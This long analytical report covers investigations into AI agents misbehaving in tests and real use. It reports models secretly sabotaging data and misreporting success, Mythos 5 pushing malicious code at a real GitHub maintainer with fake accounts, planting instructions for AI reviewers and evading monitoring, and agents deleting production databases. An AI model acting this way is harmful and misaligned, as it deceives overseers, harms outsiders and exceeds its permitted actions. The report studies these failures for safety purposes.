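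Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, discuss what to conclude from a transcript that investigators found by searching for misbehavior. They ask whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in practice and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. In one of their simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at an AI company, secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, and reported that the run had succeeded.

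To see whether this was a fluke, they ran the same scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one, and the other ten models never did. The behaviour therefore recurs in Gemini, but the 95% interval for its rate runs from about 34% to 74%. A model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

The scenario also suited some models better than others, because Lynch and colleagues had refined it mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate for another model may therefore mean only that nobody had found a version that would make it misbehave. The capture-the-flag scenario has a similar bias, because Anthropic modelled it partly on things Mythos 5 had already done.

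A count can also leave out the behaviour that made a transcript striking. In another simulation, Opus 4.5 believed that its company was misreporting a safety result. When the software blocked it from emailing outside auditors, it gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and drafted a message for her to post. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated way to recognise this coaching, so in the follow-up runs they counted only cases in which the model itself disclosed confidential information. The count for Opus 4.5 was zero out of 20, partly because the researchers had also revised the scenario, but this is not evidence that the coaching was rare.

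For their main examples, they chose transcripts in which the model never said it might be in a test. This doesn't rule out evaluation awareness. In related work they cite, researchers suppressed the internal signs of such awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. The problem may be growing, since Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

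The model graders that produce the counts may also be influenced by how their labels will be used. Lynch and colleagues gave model graders 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when told that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals away, compared with 3.3% when told the same about a "compliant" label. Only the stated consequence differed, so this is good evidence that it influenced the labels. The transcripts concerned causes that Claude models tend to care about, and the result doesn't show that graders misjudged the cybersecurity runs. Leaving the consequence out of the prompt is a sensible precaution, but Claude Mythos Preview still had an error rate of 27.8% without it, down from 85.6%.

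### Searching the training records

To trace the origin of the biased reasoning, Anthropic first needed a way to measure it. Investigators built 12 scenarios that had drawn it out of Mythos 5 and other released models, ran each one five times per model, and had a grader score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models, going back to Claude 4, averaged about 4.5 to 5.9. The average was 2.4 for Mythos Preview, about 4 for Mythos 5, 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. Scores have generally fallen, but Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview. If the investigators chose the scenarios without using the two newest models, those models had an advantage.

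They then examined reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Each attempt is called an episode. If biased reasoning helped Mythos 5 earn rewards, it should have become more common as training went on. Model graders searched for episodes in which Mythos 5 recognised a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. They flagged 3.4% of episodes early in training, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late. In 42% of the flagged episodes, Mythos 5 argued, in effect, that the tests wouldn't check.

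Anthropic concludes that training wasn't obviously encouraging the behaviour. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the average can fall while a group of tasks still rewards the behaviour. The graders also rely on what the model writes, so they would miss a model that learned to break rules without discussing them.

A narrower search for the excuse used in the package incident found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, or one in 4,000, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these cases came from tasks in which the model operated a computer through its screen. Some of these tasks had faults that made the intended solution unavailable. The model guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other people's accounts and, in one episode, paid with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was "a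 sandbox anyway".

The websites in these tasks were indeed simulated, so the model's statement was true in training, as it was in the auditor's scenarios. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may learn to assume one whenever they are unsure. This is plausible, and a small share can still be many episodes in a long training run. But neither measure from training predicts the test scores well:

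| Model | Mean bias score in tests | Episodes with mild biased reasoning, late in training | "Simulated" excuse in certain computer tasks, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 2.4 | 2.1% | 0.081% |
| Mythos 5 | about 4 | 2.0% | 0.14% |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 | 2.7% | 0.21% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.5% | 0.022% |

Opus 5 has higher rates than Mythos 5 in both training columns but a much better test score. The models were trained on different mixes of tasks, which could partly explain this. Anthropic found no single root cause.

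Anthropic does suspect that flawed tasks contributed. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a freeze in spring 2026, when staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in the company's production training mix for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. To test the effect of cheating, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments where it knew cheating was possible. The companion post, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, reports that this model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations and tried to evade safety monitoring. The model had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training.

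This before-and-after comparison shows that rewarding a model for cheating often enough can make it reckless, but not that this happened with Mythos 5, which was trained on a different mix of tasks. In a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, a variant of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while Mythos 5 and the other released models never did. If rewarded cheating also explains Mythos 5's behaviour, it had a narrower effect on that model.

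### Two branches from one checkpoint

The most direct evidence about Mythos 5 comes from two training branches that continued from the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning. One branch had more alignment environments, which are tasks designed to teach a model where to stop. For example, a task may be impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts this and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. The other branch, with fewer of these environments, became the released Mythos 5.

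| Version | Mean bias score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Common checkpoint | 5.2 | 6 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

Comparing the two branches supports a causal claim better than the trend across models does. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may differ in size, data and every stage of training, and any of these could explain their scores. The two branches share everything up to the checkpoint, so only later differences can explain the gap between them. The score fell by 2.4 points in the branch with the alignment environments, but it also fell by 1.1 points in the released branch, which shows how much it would have fallen without them. The remaining 1.3 points are therefore a better estimate of the environments' effect.

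But the alignment environments may not have been the only later difference. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 before its release. For the second, it left out these environments and also changed the rewards to penalise unnecessary clarifying questions. It released the second version, which employees found much more usable. It is unclear from the assessment whether the better-scoring branch is the first version. If it is, the new penalty could explain part of the gap, because a model that has learned not to ask questions may be less likely to ask whether a system is in scope.

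The comparison also has only one training run per branch. Repeating the bias test measures each finished model more precisely, but it can't show how much two training runs with identical settings would differ by chance. Anthropic's alignment tests at the time found only a small difference between the two versions, within the variation it had seen between earlier runs. Like a transcript replay, the comparison needs a baseline for chance variation, which would take several training runs per branch, each far more expensive than a replay. The choice of scenarios may also have exaggerated the gap, because the investigators built the bias test from situations that had produced biased reasoning in the released Mythos 5, but not necessarily in the other branch.

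Anthropic now considers leaving out the alignment environments a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 worse. That reasonably explains why the released model kept more of its bias, but not where the bias came from, since the score was already 5.2 when the branches separated. The comparison also used only simulated tests. Replaying the original transcript from action 67 with the other branch would show whether the extra training made the model less likely to upload the package, although that branch, too, would start after 66 actions it hadn't taken.

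## The UK AI Security Institute incident, investigated twice

Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in a test that Anthropic didn't run. In July 2026, it tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute and Anthropic each investigated why and published their results on 23 October. Both teams replayed the attack with altered notes, but they started from different points and got answers that at first seem opposite.

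### The July incident

After its security alert, the institute reviewed the 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise on simulated networks. It had left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Seven models took part, including Mythos 5 with 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 35. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

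The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then noticed that the simulated network regularly contacted the code-sharing site GitHub, and wrongly assumed that a project there was part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. A suspicious outsider opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

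The ten runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left. Some of the 19 actions may therefore trace back to one early run, so nine runs in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack by itself.

The transcript is mixed evidence of what the model believed. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the model ruling out one method early on because it would cause real-world harm. The model then went back and forth over whether it was in a simulation. Eventually it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and carried on.

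Another passage reads as if the agent was refusing to plan any more deception. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, the institute's October report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) say they think it came from a different model, which was supposed to summarise the agent's reasoning and refused to summarise this part. When the investigators ran replays with summarised reasoning, similar refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model. Anyone who had only the summary could easily have mistaken the summariser's refusal for Mythos 5's own. The investigators used the full chain of thought for their analysis.

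### The first list of causes

In August, before it had run these replays, AISI listed several contributing causes:

- The agent pursued its goal persistently and looked for routes its operators hadn't intended.
- The task was very hard, and faulty instructions made some runs harder.
- Internet access was open, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
- Nobody had told the agent not to use the internet against people or to avoid deceiving them.

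Open internet access and weak monitoring explain how the attack was possible and why it went on for so long, but not why ten runs went wrong and 112 didn't, since the same conditions applied to all of them.

The faulty instructions are a better candidate explanation because only some runs had them. They forbade the agent to use the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with such instructions. But the institute also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

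The missing prohibition, like the invented rule against deleting audit logs on reports-2, points to a fix more than to a cause.

### Editing the agent's notes

The October replays tested what Mythos 5 would have needed to know in order to stop. Järviniemi and colleagues changed the model's information by editing its compaction summary:

1. They cut the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and produced a summary with the usual compaction process.
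2. They corrected misleading words in it. The original summary called real people "personas", for example.
3. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications, chosen at random. One said that the account was long-standing and older than the exercise. Another said that the attack would affect real people. Others removed details that Mythos 5 had treated as signs of a staged account.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator made up the tool results. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

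The investigators ran 25 samples at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. They counted a model as continuing the attack if it completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With 16 edits, it still attacked in all 25 samples, which puts the true attack rate at 87% or more with 95% confidence.

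The investigators then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the maintainer. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. For a share *p̂* of *n* samples, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With *p̂* = 0.12 and *n* = 25, the confidence interval runs from 4% to 30%. The prohibition clearly had a large effect, but this range is too wide to establish how often the model would ignore the prohibition. The institute points out that such a rule would normally appear in the instructions, where it might carry more weight than in a summary.

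In the incident with the similarly named company, Opus 4.7 mostly stopped when a notice denied it access. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It attacked even when one of the 16 edits stated that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets, and only a direct order stopped most of the attacks.

Another edit added a note that nothing in the simulated network used the project's releases, so the attack couldn't reach the flag. A model trying only to finish the task should then have dropped the plan. But Mythos 5 may not have believed the note. As the attack went on, it said more and more often, when asked, that attacking the maintainer would help it solve the exercise.

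The edits also left most of the old plan in place. The summary still listed the malicious code change as a next step, alongside statements that its targets were real and out of scope. In at least one sample, Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly discussed the contradictions. A fairer test of the effect of those facts alone would also remove the plan. If the attacks then stopped, the plan would be a large part of the explanation.

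### Why Anthropic's edits worked better

Anthropic also edited the model's notes. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), in one set of replays, before the attack began, the investigators added a warning that the model's actions could harm real people. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 started the attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the investigators inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

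| Starting point and edit | Attacked without the edit | Attacked with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack: warning about real people (Anthropic) | 83% | 13% |
| During the attack: evidence that the developers are real (Anthropic) | 98% | 95% |
| During the attack: 16 clarifications (institute) | about 100% | 100% |
| During the attack: the same, plus a prohibition (institute) | 100% | 12% |

The two teams' results agree if we account for where the replays started. When the institute's replays began, Mythos 5 had already posted a malicious message on the project's page and was about to make the code change. As expected, the institute's results resemble those from Anthropic's replays that started in the middle of the attack.

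The drop from 83% to 13% is too large to be chance. If both versions were replayed equally often, these percentages require at least 23 replays of each. With only 23, the margin of error on the 70-point drop would be about 21 points. The rise from 2% to 5% is much less certain. With 100 replays of each version, its margin of error would be about 5 points, so the evidence may have had no effect.

Anthropic calls the resistance to stopping "momentum", as it did in September. It says the model concluded from its own progress notes that it had already validated the route. This is plausible because the notes in this run did describe the people as personas. But the institute corrected that wording in every version, and Mythos 5 attacked just as reliably. The misleading wording wasn't needed to keep the attack going, although it may have helped to start it.

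Neither set of replays fully separates the effect of momentum from the effect of what the model learned during the attack. By the time the attack began, Mythos 5 had spent many hours on the exercise and run out of permitted ideas. Investigators could try to separate the two effects by starting replays from the later point with a summary that recorded the same failures but left out the earlier attack on the maintainer.

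### When answers and actions disagree

In the institute's main comparison, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked after agreeing that this would hurt someone, as Mythos 5 had. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. When a model held back, it typically left the earlier malicious message in place.

The size of the gap depends partly on the question. When the investigators asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap, and the other models showed little or none. Answers to the two questions can differ because malicious code on a public site might hurt somebody else even if the maintainer is part of the exercise.

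Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Testing this would require details of the model's training, which the institute doesn't have.

A simpler possibility is that the models don't think about harm unless someone asks. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs in the replays contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model didn't weigh harm in writing and then dismiss it. The follow-up question may have prompted the model to think about harm, just as it may have prompted Opus 4.7 to admit afterward that it had no permission.

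This doesn't cover every case. In one run, Opus 5 wrote that it should weigh the risk of harming real people, investigated further, decided that the maintainer was simulated, and then attacked. In Anthropic's September tests, Mythos 5 rarely changed course even after investigators had made it think about harm. Investigators could measure the effect of the question itself by asking it mid-task, leaving the answer in the transcript, and letting the model continue. If attacks became rare, most of the gap would be due to thoughtlessness.

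### Fifteen bad arguments

Mythos 5 often defended its plan by arguing that the maintainer was part of the exercise. The institute collected 15 kinds of justification it considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared when a model had to say whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used more of them per answer than any other model in the comparison.

The model's most common argument, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for Claude, which it took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human developer who uses Claude as a coding assistant would have the same file. In 83% of answers, the model pointed to a profile that mentioned AI coding tools, which is equally common among real developers. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of the solution. This is circular because it assumes that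 attacking the maintainer is the intended route. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, the same mistake it had made before uploading its malicious package.

The investigators consider this good evidence of biased reasoning, for two reasons. Mythos 5 made these mistakes more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. And every invalid argument supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

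The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. The maintainer was a stranger, so a model that said so had plenty of sound arguments and little need for bad ones. The investigators also drew up their list from arguments they had seen in the models' answers. A balanced test would add a case in which the maintainer is part of the exercise and the model would benefit from believing otherwise. If the model's bad arguments then supported the conclusion that the maintainer was a real person, bias would be by far the best explanation.

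Following the model over time gives better evidence. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the investigators asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it called the maintainer simulated increasingly often, and its answers contained more invalid arguments. The investigators also had Opus 5 read the tool calls and results, without Mythos 5's reasoning, and judge whether the new information linked the maintainer to the exercise. Opus 5 judged that the information was evidence against a link in 18 runs, made no difference in six, and favoured a link in only one.

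Mythos 5 had drifted the same way during the package upload. The institute's runs add a count of where the evidence pointed, but they still can't distinguish bias from inertia.

The investigators also told models to check for themselves whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 always concluded that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models usually concluded that the maintainer was real. The tool results came from a simulator, so it isn't clear which conclusion was reasonable. The comparison between models is more useful than Mythos 5's score.

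### A hundred new scenarios

To see whether Mythos 5 would begin such an attack in another exercise, the institute generated 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them, using its own version of Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic. Each run started with a summary of many failed attempts, much like the one in the July run. The model was told which targets were in scope, and the investigators recorded how far it went towards attacking someone else.

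| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back, when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
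| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The July attack was therefore not a fluke for Mythos 5, at least in exercises that begin with a long record of failure. A model's reasons for not attacking matter as much as its attack rate. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be impractical. A more capable model with the same attitude might attack, and the institute thinks this may partly explain why the newer GPT models attacked more often.

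The 8% figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low. The model reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs ended early, when they reached the limit on how much text it could process. It had created a fake identity in 27% of runs, so some of those attacks may have been cut off before they were complete.

Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never launched an attack here, but in the replays they often continued the one they inherited. Part of the difference is that merely preparing an attack counted in the replays. But the difference also fits the idea that stopping an attack already under way is much harder than not starting one.

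GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other models in fewer than 10%. The institute therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay results and gave its figures only in an appendix. The 32% in the table may overstate how often it would do the same to real people. However, it was still breaking the rules of its task, and the institute advises evaluators not to dismiss such behaviour. In July, Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated when they were real. OpenAI has found models expressing the same suspicion in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work is real.

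### The other transcripts and the charge of dishonesty

Anthropic also examined the eight other Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. XenoSpectrum reports that in six, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. In five, it expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. In others, it put up a fake payment page to spread malware or tried to log in to a real developer's account. Investigators confirmed no break-in as a result. These runs support the institute's view that the problem went beyond one bad decision about one project, though some agents may have been building on what earlier ones left behind.

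Anthropic rated the main attack about as serious as the package upload. The attack departed somewhat less from the task than the upload did, because Mythos 5 had tried the permitted methods first. But Anthropic called the social engineering "a severe form of dishonesty", which the company had not seen in any internal evaluation. When a reviewer found problems in the code, the model described them as an honest mistake, pretended to correct them and tried to put the malicious code back.

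Anthropic's September assessment had found no attempt at concealment in the package upload. In July, by contrast, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless so that it would mislead the people reviewing the code, and it planned this openly in its chain of thought. According to Infobae, Anthropic believes the model stayed focused on its assigned task throughout and wasn't pursuing goals of its own.

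Whether "dishonesty" is the right word depends partly on what the model believed, since deceiving an invented character can be a legitimate move in a security exercise. That defence is weak here because the model's reasoning treated the maintainer as staged but described other people in the same conversation as real. In one replay, it hesitated over a public discussion thread because a real user was active there, then decided the setup was "presumably staged". A model that thinks it may be talking to real people takes a serious risk with them when it lies, even if it privately calls the main target a simulation.

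Anthropic also argues that its normal safeguards would have blocked the attack immediately. That is reassuring about this kind of cyberattack, but those safeguards look for cyber misuse and wouldn't necessarily catch an office agent that deceived a colleague to finish a report. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic says the underlying failures aren't specific to cyber incidents.

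### Better training or recognition of the test?

Both teams found that newer models behaved better. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model started the GitHub attack in 0% to 13% of cases, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* gives the same figures. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. The institute says it can't tell, because the newer Claude models also recognised more often that someone was testing their alignment.

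In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The newer Claude models did both much more often. The investigators also read Opus 5.5's transcripts and found that such suspicions generally led it not to attack.

A simple calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose a newer model never attacks when it recognises the test, which happens in a share *q* of runs, and attacks at a rate *r* otherwise. The measured rate is then

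$$\text{measured rate} = (1-q)\,r$$

If Mythos 5.1 were secretly as aggressive as Mythos 5, *r* would be about 60%, and the model would have to recognise the test in about 99% of runs to bring the measured rate down to 0.3%. That measured rate comes from one attack in 300 runs, so the 99% figure could be as low as 97% after allowing for chance. If the model recognised the test in 80% of runs, its attack rate in the other runs would be under 2%, still far below that of Mythos 5.

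Recognition can therefore explain the whole improvement only if the model recognised the test in almost every run. This is possible, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The calculation also assumes that recognition is unrelated to how tempting the attack was. If a model is more likely to suspect a test when the attack is more tempting, the runs where it suspects nothing will mostly be those with little temptation. Their low attack rate would then be weak evidence of how the model would respond to a tempting attack if it suspected nothing.

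The suspicion may not be what stops the model, either. A cautious model might decline because the only way forward was to attack a stranger, and also remark that this looked like a test. To find out, investigators would have to change the suspicion itself, for example by suppressing the internal signs of it, as researchers did with Sonnet 4.5. The same experiment on Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5 would provide direct evidence on this disagreement.

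Running newer models through the original exercise with the real internet would also be informative, but would risk another attack on a stranger. The institute tightened its controls and resumed most of its evaluations at the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It will keep capture-the-flag tests offline until it has stricter controls. This protects the public, but it also means that models that suspect the internet is simulated will be right more often.

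### How independent the two investigations are, and METR's review

AISI and Anthropic investigated the incident partly independently. They wrote separate reports and ran different experiments, but they discussed their findings with each other. Kumari describes the October publications as a joint review, while AISI (2026) calls Anthropic's analysis independent. Under an agreement between the teams, a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive details.

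The two investigations also shared some tools and ideas. The institute used Opus 5, itself one of the models under test, to classify all the models' outputs and run the simulated scenarios. Its main hypothesis, biased reasoning, had already appeared in Anthropic's September assessment. Both investigations agree that Mythos 5 rarely stops once an attack has begun, and this agreement is still useful because they used different edits to reach it. It supports their shared interpretation of the model's reasoning less strongly, since the same mistake could affect both.

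A third party could help, especially because both teams have something at stake. Anthropic built the model, and the institute designed the test that exposed strangers to it. In August the institute said it intended to have METR review the incident, and by October it was sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published a review.

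METR has published other work that readers could mistake for this investigation. Together with Redwood Research, it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined one part of a company-wide risk assessment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions and they didn't change their conclusions. METR's separate investigation of Anthropic's own incidents has broader terms. Anthropic has agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of those incidents, which would let METR look for similar behaviour that nobody flagged.

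## Agents in everyday use: deleted databases and unintended website actions

Anthropic and the UK institute could rerun Mythos 5 from any point in a full transcript. Customers whose agents go wrong usually have much less to work with, and companies have published little about such cases, though there may be many. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026, some of them in real-world use. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts to get around safeguards, so it is a poor guide to how often agents cause harm. The best-known customer cases are those the customers made public themselves.

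### The Replit agent's account

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code for users. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports his complaint that the agent deleted a database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission.

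When Lemkin asked the agent what it had done, it replied that it had violated explicit instructions, destroyed months of work and "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. When asked for a score, it rated the damage 95 out of 100. It also told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, couldn't restore the database.

That last answer was wrong. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's post reporting that the rollback had worked. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the company had backups. Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune (2025) writes that Lemkin did it manually, while an article based on an interview with Masad, reprinted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit.

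| What the agent said | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It had broken explicit instructions | Lemkin says he had given them, and Masad confirmed the deletion |
| A rollback was impossible | The rollback worked |
| It had destroyed months of work | Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, and the data came back |
| It had panicked | None |

The agent was right about the instructions, which were in its conversation, but wrong about the rollback, which depended on how Replit's systems worked. Fortune says the agent may have made up its answer or may not have known what recovery options existed. Replit could have narrowed this down by checking whether the agent's instructions described the rollback function and whether the agent had tried it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback reverses database changes. But the guide also said that a rollback affects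 the "development environment". The agent had deleted a production database, the kind that a live app uses, so even an agent that had read the guide could still have been unsure whether a rollback would work.

According to the guide, a rollback also reverses the AI's conversation context, so restoring the data could remove part of the record of how the agent came to delete it. It is safer for investigators to save a copy of the transcript before rolling back.

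### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its recent backups. The founder, Crane, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

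The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* summarises Crane's account, in which the agent came across mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS hadn't realised the token would allow this. The Verge advises some caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot itself.

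Other records can confirm some of that story. Railway's logs should show which token made the request and what that request deleted, but they can't show that the agent meant to fix a credential problem. To check that, an investigator would need the agent's reasoning and tool calls from before the deletion, because Crane asked the agent to explain itself only afterwards.

The company first had to use a three-month-old backup. Railway later restored the lost data from off-site copies, according to Particle's *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Particle also reports that Railway's interface required no confirmation and didn't limit the token to one environment. These weaknesses explain how one request could do so much damage, but not why the agent sent it. Replit's main fix, automatically separating development databases from production ones, doesn't explain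 why its agent acted as it did either.

Investigators could learn more about the cause by replaying the run from just after the credential error, with an added tool result stating that the volume held live customer data. If the agent then did not delete the volume, the original deletion would look like a mistake about what the volume contained. If it deleted the volume anyway, recklessness would be the better explanation.

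### Why a confession is a new answer

When Lemkin asked his agent why it had deleted the database, the model generated a reply from the conversation so far, which ended with his question. It had no stored record of the calculation that had produced the delete command. The model may be able to reconstruct some of what led to the command by rereading the conversation, but it may also have less information than it had at the time, because many products drop earlier reasoning from later turns and compaction can remove tool results.

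The conversation also contains new material by then, including the user's anger and the news that something went wrong. A model trained to be helpful and polite may well apologise whether or not it was at fault. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a blog post in which the software founder Drew Breunig argues that questioning a model about its actions proves nothing. He writes that after a failed session the model almost always apologises, even if its decision was right.

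As a made-up example, suppose a model apologises in 95% of cases where it made a mistake and in 85% of cases where an angry user wrongly accuses it of one. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, an apology would raise the chance of a real mistake only from 50% to about 53%.

Breunig was writing about a dispute over whether Claude deliberately sabotages its users' work. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, published excerpts from his logs and said that Claude had made up an ethical rule and passed it to its subagents. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied any intent to sabotage. He attributed some of the complaints to excessive caution, with Claude holding too firmly to rules it sets for itself during a long task.

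The logs could fit both readings, and asking Claude to choose between them would add little. Investigators would learn more by deleting the rule where it first appears and resampling from that point. If the odd behaviour usually disappeared, the rule would be an important part of the cause. If Claude kept arriving at the same rule, they would have to look earlier in the transcript for what prompted it.

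Breunig's conclusion is a little too strong, because a confession can still provide leads. If an agent names the file in which it found a token, an investigator can check whether it opened that file before the deletion, although an explanation like "I panicked" gives the investigator nothing to check in the log. The investigator can also question the agent many times in neutral wording and see whether its account changes, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

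### Anthropic's October review

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases of unintended actions that Anthropic observed in its tests and its own use of Claude. Anthropic sorted the cases into four groups and withheld the names of most of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

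The examples below come mainly from a Russian-language news report, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026).

| Group | Example | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands on a server through a software flaw | Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's computing service to run a calculation | The service kept returning an error |
| Submitting a sensitive form | Claude submitted a real government form | The practice copy didn't load |
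| Submitting a sensitive form | Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times when it should have stopped before the last step | None; it expected another screen |
| Submitting a sensitive form | Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the police | None |
| Reaching restricted data | Claude obtained an access token through a site's public dashboard and queried an agency's database | The agency charged for the data |
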